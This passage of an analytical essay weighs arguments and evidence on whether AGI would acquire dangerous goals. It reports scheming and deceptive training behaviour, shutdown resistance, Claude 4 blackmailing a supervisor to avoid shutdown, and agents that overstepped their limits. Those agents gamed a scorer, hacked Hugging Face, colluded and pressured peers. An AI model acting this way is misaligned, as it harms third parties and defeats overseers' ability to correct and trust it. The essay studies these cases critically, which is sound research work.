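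As with the warehouse robot described earlier, many goals can fit the same rewards. In Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), for example, developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. Coins are the only round gold things it ever sees, so a system that wanted round gold things in general would earn just as much reward. The argument is that only one of the goals that fit is the intended one, so the system has probably learned one of the others.

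*Scheming AIs* examines a version of this argument that concerns scheming. A schemer, as Carlsmith uses the word, is a model that performs well in training because it expects this to help it or other AIs gain power later. Such a model must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the task that developers are scoring, and believe that good behaviour now will help it get what it wants later.

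A model could reason like this whether it wanted to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. A non-schemer needs a much more specific goal to earn high reward, such as getting the gold coins themselves. So more kinds of schemer than non-schemer would do well in training, and if we went by that count alone, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that by the same reasoning, neural networks would never generalise beyond their training examples. Their example is a network learning to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems, and the network was trained on 992 of them. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems, right or wrong, has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways get nearly every new problem wrong, so by the counting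 argument the network should have learned one of them, but such networks do learn to solve new problems.

Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite researchers who deliberately trained networks to do almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of these networks were very similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Larger networks can represent even more bad solutions, yet they usually generalise better than small ones.

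Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. We draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a straight line at random between two points on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

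| How we choose the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Choose both ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point on a random radius, and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method is a reasonable way to choose a line at random, so the question has no answer until we know which one is being used. Similarly, we can't say how likely a random goal is to be dangerous without knowing how training selects goals.

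Carlsmith replied that success at addition is weaker evidence about schemers than Belrose and Pope think. It shows that training favours some property that only networks that generalise have. To conclude that training also works against schemers, we would have to identify that property and show that schemers lack it. A schemer isn't obviously like a network that fails on new sums, because the schemer pursues the same goal before and after training and only its opportunities change.

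If training favours simplicity, it might even favour schemers, because a schemer can have almost any simple goal, as long as the goal extends far enough into the future. But a schemer also has to work out how to behave in training, and in *Scheming AIs* Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of the kind Carlsmith asks for. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. They also think that schemers need long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into a network that works like a collection of shallower ones. This second argument is less reassuring now that models write out their reasoning step by step, because the whole chain no longer has to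 fit into one pass through the network.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a more cautious version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still do well in training, so we should take scheming seriously unless someone can explain why training would not select a schemer. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the ratio hardly matters. But if we know nothing about his tastes, it would be odd to be confident that he didn't go to a Chinese restaurant.

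Belrose and Pope point out that the hazy argument would also have given weight to the idea that networks can't generalise. Carlsmith accepts this, but thinks it was reasonable to take that idea seriously before the evidence was available. He seems right. Counting possibilities can give us a reason not to dismiss one we know little about, but better information about training should quickly override that reason.

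Even the hazy version assumes that scheming would work, which Carlsmith doubts. He imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering his brain to make him better at stacking bricks. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or wanting to give to different charities. Likewise, training might change a model's goal even if the model behaved well to protect it.

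Belrose and Pope also question whether there are hidden goals to count. A frog that snaps at a fly could be described as aiming at flies or at small black dots. They think no fact about the frog's inner workings settles which description is right, because talk of goals is a way of summarising behaviour, and evolution only had to produce frogs that got fed. By the same reasoning, developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. For an AGI, though, those may include situations that nobody could safely test, such as a real chance to take control, and how it would behave there matters whether or not we describe that behaviour as pursuing a goal.

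### Systems that understand what people mean

Many stories of AI disaster involve a machine that follows a badly worded goal to the letter. Thorstad quotes one from Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to this sort of mistake.

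Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model available. He told it that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. It also rejected hoarding keys and leaving the chests shut. Thorstad expects goals to misgeneralise less often and less widely as systems become more capable and train in a broader range of situations.

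There is some evidence for this beyond chatbots' answers. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models that learned to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming or in other languages.

The usual reply is that understanding a value is not the same as having it, as Dung said about moral knowledge. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can tell what people would want, but it doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if it had a lot of power and something to gain.

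Thorstad put the bad wording in a prompt, whereas reward mis-specification happens in training. If the people grading a model's work prefer a convincing report to an honest one, a model that understands people well will be better at writing the convincing report. Better understanding would prevent some misinterpretations, but it could make a faulty reward easier to exploit.

Carlsmith is between the two sides. He agrees that a model can know what honesty is without caring about it, but thinks that learning human concepts so early makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. This weakens premise 3 but doesn't refute it, and he still finds it quite plausible that powerful AIs will have importantly alien motives.

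### Strange motives without disaster

Carlsmith argues that even if premise 3 is true, disaster does not necessarily follow. (He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and says he was speaking only for himself.) His example is image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture so that a program misclassifies it in a way no person would, which suggests that the program processes pictures very differently from us. The program may still be reliable enough for practical use, even on kinds of pictures that were not in its training. An AI with strange motives might be similar. The strangeness would cause a catastrophe only if it appeared in a situation the AI actually met and led the AI to do something catastrophic.

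Premise 4 is about the world an AI would want most, which matters a great deal if the AI is going to remake the world. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to do this without ever correcting it. Carlsmith accepts that current techniques can't produce one, because even slightly wrong values could ruin the result if a superintelligence pursued them to the limit. But he thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to do things like deceive its overseers or resist shutdown. This would leave more room for error, just as a shopkeeper could safely employ either of two people who disagree about exactly what counts as stealing.

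Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is a better near-term aim, but expect attempts at it to fail. Carlsmith concedes that it has serious problems. An AI that also cares about long-term results may look for a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover. Strange motives are also harder to predict, and an AI that has them must behave safely the first time it gets a real chance to do catastrophic harm. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives would be extremely dangerous, and hopes earlier systems could help people find a better approach.

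*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how that might happen. Developers might first build an AI they could trust with research projects that would take a person a year. That AI could then help build one they could trust with two-year projects, and so on, so no system would have to align another vastly more intelligent than itself.

The book argues against plans like this that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI until someone had solved the problem. The disagreement is partly about whether many ordinary researchers' projects could add up to what a genius could do, and partly about whether anyone could check the work. One commenter on the reply observed that Claude, Anthropic's language model, still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where cheating is much easier to detect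 than it would be in alignment research.

### Alignment by default, or ruthlessness

By late 2025 some people working on AI safety were arguing that alignment was basically happening by default. Developers kept adding reinforcement learning, which the older warnings suggested would produce worse and worse goals, but the models mostly got better at doing what the developers intended. The optimists explained this by saying that models learn the difference between good and bad conduct in pre-training, so a little further training is enough to make them behave well. Others said this did not match their experience of models that invented quotations and presented them as real.

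Steven Byrnes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), agrees that today's language models are not ruthless but expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be so by default. He thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what people already know. To go further, it would have to search for whatever actions would achieve its goals. Byrnes thinks systems that work this way are ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it, and that nobody knows a method that would work on a superintelligence. In his view, if developers tried to teach such a system that lying is bad, it would instead learn that getting caught lying is bad, and if they wanted it to keep someone happy, it might drug that person.

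Byrnes expects this outcome whether a new kind of AI replaces language models or someone modifies language models to search in this way. To explain why, he imagines sealing millions of AIs in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented language, science and industry without outside help, but he thinks today's language models could not do anything comparable. To do so, a system would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he thinks it would have to judge them by their results. Over the centuries, what it had learned from human writing would matter less and less.

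Byrnes gives a good reason why well-behaved language models might not lead to a well-behaved superintelligence, but his view is hard to test on those models because he attributes their good behaviour to imitation. His evidence of ruthlessness comes largely from older reinforcement-learning agents, which were not first trained on human writing. In a comment on the essay, one reader asked why a system couldn't learn from people both how to invent things and the social instincts that keep most inventors from being ruthless. The reader also pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training. Watching whether models become more ruthless as that share grows would partly test Byrnes's expectation.

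### What each side would have to show

Anyone who claims that training will almost certainly give an AGI disastrous goals has to explain what training favours, and why this would lead to goals bad enough for the system to accept humanity's loss of control. A count of possible goals doesn't explain that, and the comparison with evolution explains only part of it. Anyone making this claim also has to show why developers wouldn't notice and correct the problem in time.

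Someone who is just as sure that an AGI would have the goals its developers intended needs evidence that good behaviour lasts as systems become more capable and learn less from human writing and more from results. They also need evidence that it lasts when a system has a real opportunity to take power and knows that nobody is testing it. A chatbot's sensible answers about cancer and keys are not enough to establish this.

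The claim that training could well give an AGI dangerous goals is easier to support. Small systems have already learned goals that nobody intended, and no one can yet reliably predict what goals a much more capable system would learn.

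## What tests and incidents with present systems can show

Nobody can test an AGI yet, so researchers test existing language models and agents. A test shows what one system did in one setting. Anyone who uses it to support a claim about AGI also needs a reason to think the behaviour would persist, or become more common, in far more capable systems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how people use tests to argue that future AI will resist being switched off. They start with evidence that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. They infer that some leading future systems will also resist unless developers do a good deal to prevent it, and then that some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad expects few sceptics to dispute the evidence or the first inference. The second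 inference is much larger, because no test so far has involved a system that could cause such a catastrophe.

In a well-known 2025 experiment, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

What such a result shows depends partly on whether the researchers prompted the behaviour. In this case they supplied both the threat to the system and the material for blackmail. It also depends on how many scenarios they tried before one worked, since with enough attempts someone can probably get a language model to do almost anything. It matters too how often the behaviour occurred, whether it becomes more common as systems become more capable, and whether there is a more ordinary explanation, such as a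 misunderstood instruction.

A result of zero failures needs the same care. If a system misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. After 1,000 clean runs, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. A rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 cases in a million uses, and the calculation applies only to situations like those in the test.

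### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

If capable systems tend to become more consistent, as the coherence argument predicts, larger language models should already show signs of it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found such signs in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then presented the events in pairs to 23 language models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then combined the answers into a probability that the model preferred one event to the other.

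They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, as the victim of the money pump does. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight patterns of answers are cycles. The figure fell as models' scores on a general-knowledge test rose, and it was below 1 per cent in the largest models. Larger models also had more definite preferences. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense, and reported cases in which a model valued itself above people.

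The study covers many models and finds a clear trend. But it mostly records models' stated preferences, and a model could rank events consistently in a questionnaire without that ranking affecting how it does its work. The format also forces an answer, so Thornley's agent, which leaves some options unranked, would still have to pick A or B.

Imitation of human writing might explain part of the result. People mostly agree that certain events are better than others, so a model that has learned to write like a sensible person would rank events in a sensible order. Mazeika and colleagues think the answers fit a single scale too well for the models to be merely repeating opinions, but a good imitation of one consistent person would fit a single scale too. Whether the preferences are copied matters less if they guide what the model does, because a copied preference can affect its choices as much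 as any other.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at models' mistakes instead. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. If it is just unreliable, or "a hot mess", its mistakes should vary. To measure the difference, they divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". In this simplified example, the right answer is 10 and each system tries twice.

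| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 11 and 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 6 and 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were about as accurate as its shorter ones but noticeably less coherent, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

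Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

This conclusion drew a lot of criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper uses "incoherence" in a technical sense that differs from the ordinary one, and that no result of its experiments would have justified conclusions about future alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain the results. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the measure lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes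 and remedies.

A critic also imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked whether its high incoherence should reassure anyone that it would not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this would be a much better position. He has a point, because bias is measured from the intended answer, so on average this model would do what people intended, though it would have shown this only on the tasks in the test.

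The study's main weakness is its choice of tasks. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no significant reward mis-specification, the fault that led the tomato-watering agent to put a bucket over its head. They worry that if developers did reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. We can therefore learn little from their results about the case that most concerns people who expect training to produce bad goals.

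The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers before looking for cycles, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of one model's attempts at the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. A model can have a fairly consistent ranking on average and still be erratic in any one long task. An AGI might be like that too, unless its developers found a good way for it to correct its own mistakes.

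### Whether models resist being switched off

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models would sabotage a shutdown to finish their work. Thorstad describes the group's fullest study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three models that Thorstad calls the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

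On these figures, resistance seems to increase with capability. But the researchers counted only successful resistance, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to get round the shutdown. The pattern also changed when the user told models to allow shutdown, with resistance falling to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's figure was still 67 per cent when the user told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2 per cent when the user said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

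The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the results of 1,000 runs under each set of conditions.

| Conditions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions to solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown | 7% |
| An added warning that a shutdown might come and that Gemini must allow it | 84% |
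| A clear statement that shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, plus the news that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the work is done | 100% |

The 7 per cent is not comparable with Palisade's figures because Google DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if Gemini just looked around before complying. Some failures were also misunderstandings, in which Gemini stopped responding because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. The clear instructions therefore also clarified how to comply. The same instructions worked on o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

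When Gemini did not comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. If Gemini had such a drive, it should have resisted most when told that a newer model would replace it, and should not have complied so readily once its work was done. Palisade's researchers had not claimed that models wanted to survive, and they also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task.

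One reader of the Google DeepMind post thought this explanation conceded the main point. Instrumental convergence does not require a machine to value survival for its own sake, and Gemini had apparently avoided shutdown to finish its task. The reader added that clear instructions can suppress one kind of bad behaviour at a time, but developers can't list every harmful action that might help with a task.

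One of the investigators replied that avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task is different from having a general tendency, acquired in training, to stay switched on. He thought the first explained all the results. The reader answered that a system would only need to think harder to see that staying on helps with most tasks.

They largely agree about what Gemini did but disagree about whether obedience will keep outweighing this kind of reasoning as systems become more capable. The experiment can't settle that because both the task and the order to shut down came from the user. A more informative experiment would give a model a goal through training and then tell it clearly to stop.

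Thorstad is sceptical about what these tests show. None of them involved significant harm, the Palisade study used only one task, and most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction to comply came from one model. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even be evidence against widespread resistance. His scepticism seems a fair reply to anyone who cites the tests as evidence that an AGI would fight its operators. But the tests do show that capable models can get round a shutdown when nobody has told them which instruction matters more, which people will sometimes forget to do.

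Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models without being given that goal. They did this more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might have picked up the pattern from human writing, in which people protect their families and sometimes strangers, or that they might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the models were imitating people, we would have less reason to expect the behaviour in a system that learned mainly from results. But a model that copies human loyalty could still get in the way of someone trying to switch off a dangerous system.

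### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Many of the agents, which were supposed to work separately, found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

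METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and soon found out how to produce answers that would have passed. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, but the agents were trying to fool it and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

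METR used an AI model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was growing fastest. Most had several motives. 97 sought access to the scorer or information about it, 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts, 66 sought shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 sought to help other agents. Access to the scorer or information about it was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

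Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited them to one method of breaking into one target. But the circumstances encouraged something like this attack, because the agents were in a hacking test, many had an impossible task, and some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why these agents accepted work from one another so readily.

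It is harder to say how common such behaviour is. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours joined the attack. Yet 700 agents out of tens of thousands is only a few per cent, and most of the rest never found the others. We can't infer from either figure what a typical agent would do if it had the chance. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a highly persistent research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. We can't tell which model was more inclined to join without knowing how many copies of each took the test.

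The attack supports part of the argument about power-seeking. The agents acquired credentials, computing resources and access to other people's systems because these seemed useful for passing a test. Many had no clear plan for how the attack would help and were just looking for something worth sharing. They did real damage in pursuit of an ordinary goal, so a system doesn't need grand ambitions to break into other people's computers.

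But the attack is not evidence that agents with different final goals would all seek power. These agents were copies of two models, were taking the same test, and wanted much the same thing. METR's findings about their motive also give no reason to think they valued power for its own sake or wanted control over people.

The agents also showed little sign of wanting to survive. Some accepted the permanent loss of their chance to pass, or risked ending their own runs, so that others could learn more about the scorer. One coordinator assigned agents to recruit volunteers who had little computing budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured those who hesitated. By cooperating in this way, the agents did things that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have done. A group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal could be at least as hard to stop as the single,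 self-protecting machine described in many discussions of AGI.

Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. Among the exceptions, one agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. At least in this setting, knowing what people would object to had little effect on the agents' behaviour.

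METR's account has its own limits. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answers to these questions would help most with predictions about AGI.

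Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a stronger personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident a major warning shot and saying it might be the last one we get. It is certainly a warning about giving large numbers of capable agents impossible tasks and weak supervision. Whether it is also a warning about AGI depends on how similar an AGI would be to these agents.

### Whether present systems tell us anything about AGI

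*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a post from December 2023, argues that people on both sides read too much into today's models. Its concern is with systems that, like people, form a picture of the world and can quietly search for ways to get what they want. It argues that language models do not seem to do this, so their good behaviour shows only that they are not the dangerous kind of system. It compares studying them to learn about AGI to studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win a moral argument with a person.

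The author thought the limits that kept language models from making great discoveries also kept them safe, so developers who removed the limits would remove the safety too. They might do this with a small design change and still believe the system was safe because earlier ones had been.

One commenter thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement. They agreed that well-behaved chatbots are not much evidence about more powerful systems, but expected us to learn a good deal from careful experiments on present models. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to have a dangerous trait and then study it. The author conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but thought it bold to assume that an AGI would share the limits of present systems.

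The events of 2026 make the post's sharp division harder to defend. Its author expected that language models trained by the methods of the time would not develop agency, however large they became. Developers have since changed those methods, so the prediction may have been correct. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked towards a goal for days, compared plans and gave one another tasks. They were closer to the systems the author feared than the chatbots of 2023 were, although they did much of their planning in written reasoning that investigators could read.

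If we could learn almost nothing about AGI from present systems, neither the attack nor a polite chatbot would be evidence of how dangerous AGI would be. Yet some people cite the attack and dismiss the chatbot. They have one good reason to treat the two differently. A system hiding bad goals would also behave well in tests, so good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad. But good behaviour is still some evidence of safety, especially when the system doesn't seem to know it is being tested.

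A theory becomes very hard to test if its supporters treat every misbehaving model as confirmation and every well-behaved one as proof that AGI has not arrived. They can avoid this by saying in advance which results would make them less worried. Byrnes's view about reinforcement learning is partly testable in this way.

Sohl-Dickstein goes further and expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Trends have the advantage that other researchers can check them. But a trend is a good guide only while its causes persist, and a trend in answers to exam questions may be of little use in predicting how a system would behave if it had a real chance to take power.

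People who expect AGI to be safe also have to extrapolate. Gemini accepted shutdown in all 1,000 runs once its instructions were clear, but shutdown only stopped it from finishing a set of maths problems. It also often suspected a trick. In the version with only a warning, its reasoning in 89 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Anyone who takes those 1,000 runs as evidence that an AGI would let people switch it off has to explain why it would still do so when it knew the shutdown was real and had a goal of its own to protect.

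## When to believe a claim because experts make it

Few people who read about the attack on Hugging Face will go through the agents' 70,000 messages and files. Readers who believe that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer are relying on METR's investigators, who had seen the material and reached that conclusion. This seems reasonable, as long as readers remember how little time the investigators had. An expert's certainty alone seems a weaker reason to believe that an AGI would seek power, or that it would be a harmless tool.

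### Why it can be rational not to think for oneself

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that a person has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it. She needs to know that the other person has carried out the necessary inquiry. If she insisted on judging everything for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

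Scientists defer to one another too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors about the production of charmed particles. People spent about 50 working years on the equipment and about 50 more collecting the data, then measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that mattered. No single person could have done this work, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

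Hardwig limits his argument to claims for which there is evidence. A listener may trust a journalist who trusts a professor who trusts a colleague, but somebody at the end of the chain must have the evidence. In the physics case, the chain ends with people who examined photographs of particle tracks. For the claim that an AGI would resist shutdown, it ends with people who have theoretical arguments and tests of weaker systems, because nobody has observed an AGI. A listener who trusts these people can have as much reason to believe the claim as they do, but no more.

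Hardwig also admits that a layperson has no rational way to choose when the best experts disagree, and should suspend belief if possible. Experts on AI disagree sharply about whether it will cause an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. If Hardwig is right, a layperson who knows only that they disagree should adopt neither view, though she can still think the question is open and important.

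### What an argument adds to the speaker's authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky concludes that someone who knows an argument fully has very little left to learn from the authority of the person making it. In his example, a man called Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and judges it 90 per cent likely. He hears an equally surprising claim from a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and judges it 10 per cent likely. Arthur has heard only assertions, so he has to rely on who is speaking. But if one speaker explains his reasons in detail and another gives an argument full of leaps of faith, Arthur can judge the arguments.

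An expert's opinion is evidence mainly because good arguments tend to persuade experts, so it is less useful once we have assessed the arguments ourselves. Similarly, a friend's report of the temperature is useful until we read the thermometer ourselves. But if we have poor eyesight, the report is still useful after we have looked.

Most people who hear an argument about AGI are like the person with poor eyesight. They can follow the steps without knowing which objections specialists have raised or whether a cited theorem proves what the speaker says it does. For example, a reader could understand the money pump in the coherence argument and still believe that theorems had shown that any capable agent must maximise expected utility. A reader who trusted Yudkowsky would have believed the same thing. Thornley looked up the theorems and found that they don't show this.

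If an expert has already considered everything a layperson knows and much more, the layperson's own opinion adds almost nothing to the expert's. In that case, authority can make the evidence redundant for the layperson, as a reader suggested in a comment objecting to *Argument Screens Off Authority*. This isn't true as a general rule, because experts form their opinions from the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about what a layperson should do with her own reasons in such a case. Lange (2025) describes the two main views in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, which discusses when people should defer to AI systems. On one view, the authority's judgement should replace the layperson's own reasons, because she is less reliable and including them would make her conclusion less accurate. On the other, which Lange prefers, she should give the authority's judgement a lot of weight but consider it alongside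 her own reasons.

The argument for replacing one's own reasons with an authority's depends on the authority having a better record. Lange also says people should reconsider deferring when a question lies outside the authority's proven field or when a comparable authority disagrees. What an AGI would want is outside any human expert's proven field, and comparable experts disagree about it. A non-specialist should therefore treat their opinions as evidence but still use her own judgement.

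### What a listener can learn from a debate

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) identifies five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of their competence, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before.

Only specialists can check some of the statements in an expert's argument, but outsiders can check others. Outsiders can check a surprising amount of the debate about AGI. For example, they need no mathematics to see that an agent might find something useful without being willing to go to any lengths to get it. But only people who study neural networks can say much about whether training favours simple goals.

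A listener who can't understand the experts' statements can still watch how they respond to each other's points. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing the subject.

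The dispute over counting goals can help a listener judge whom to trust, even if she can't follow the example about addition. Carlsmith relies mainly on a cautious version of the argument, and concedes one of his critics' points even about that version. So if someone tells her that the sheer number of bad goals makes disaster nearly certain, without mentioning any of this, she has a reason to trust that person less.

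### How many experts agree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people who work in AI about several of the disputed properties. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

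| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools with no goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
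| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Slightly more than half of the experts expected drives for self-preservation, and more than a third expected tools without goals, so neither side can claim that experts agree with it. The statement about self-preservation is also unclear in strength and scope, so people who agreed with it may have meant quite different things.

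The three groups gave fairly similar answers about self-preservation but very different ones about turning AIs off. On these figures, safety researchers disagree with their colleagues more about whether people could stop an advanced AI than about whether it would want to keep running. But they made up only 9 per cent of the sample, at most ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

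With a response rate of about 10 per cent, people with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. Older surveys had similar problems, including those Bostrom relied on in *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that only 31 per cent of the people contacted responded, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran.

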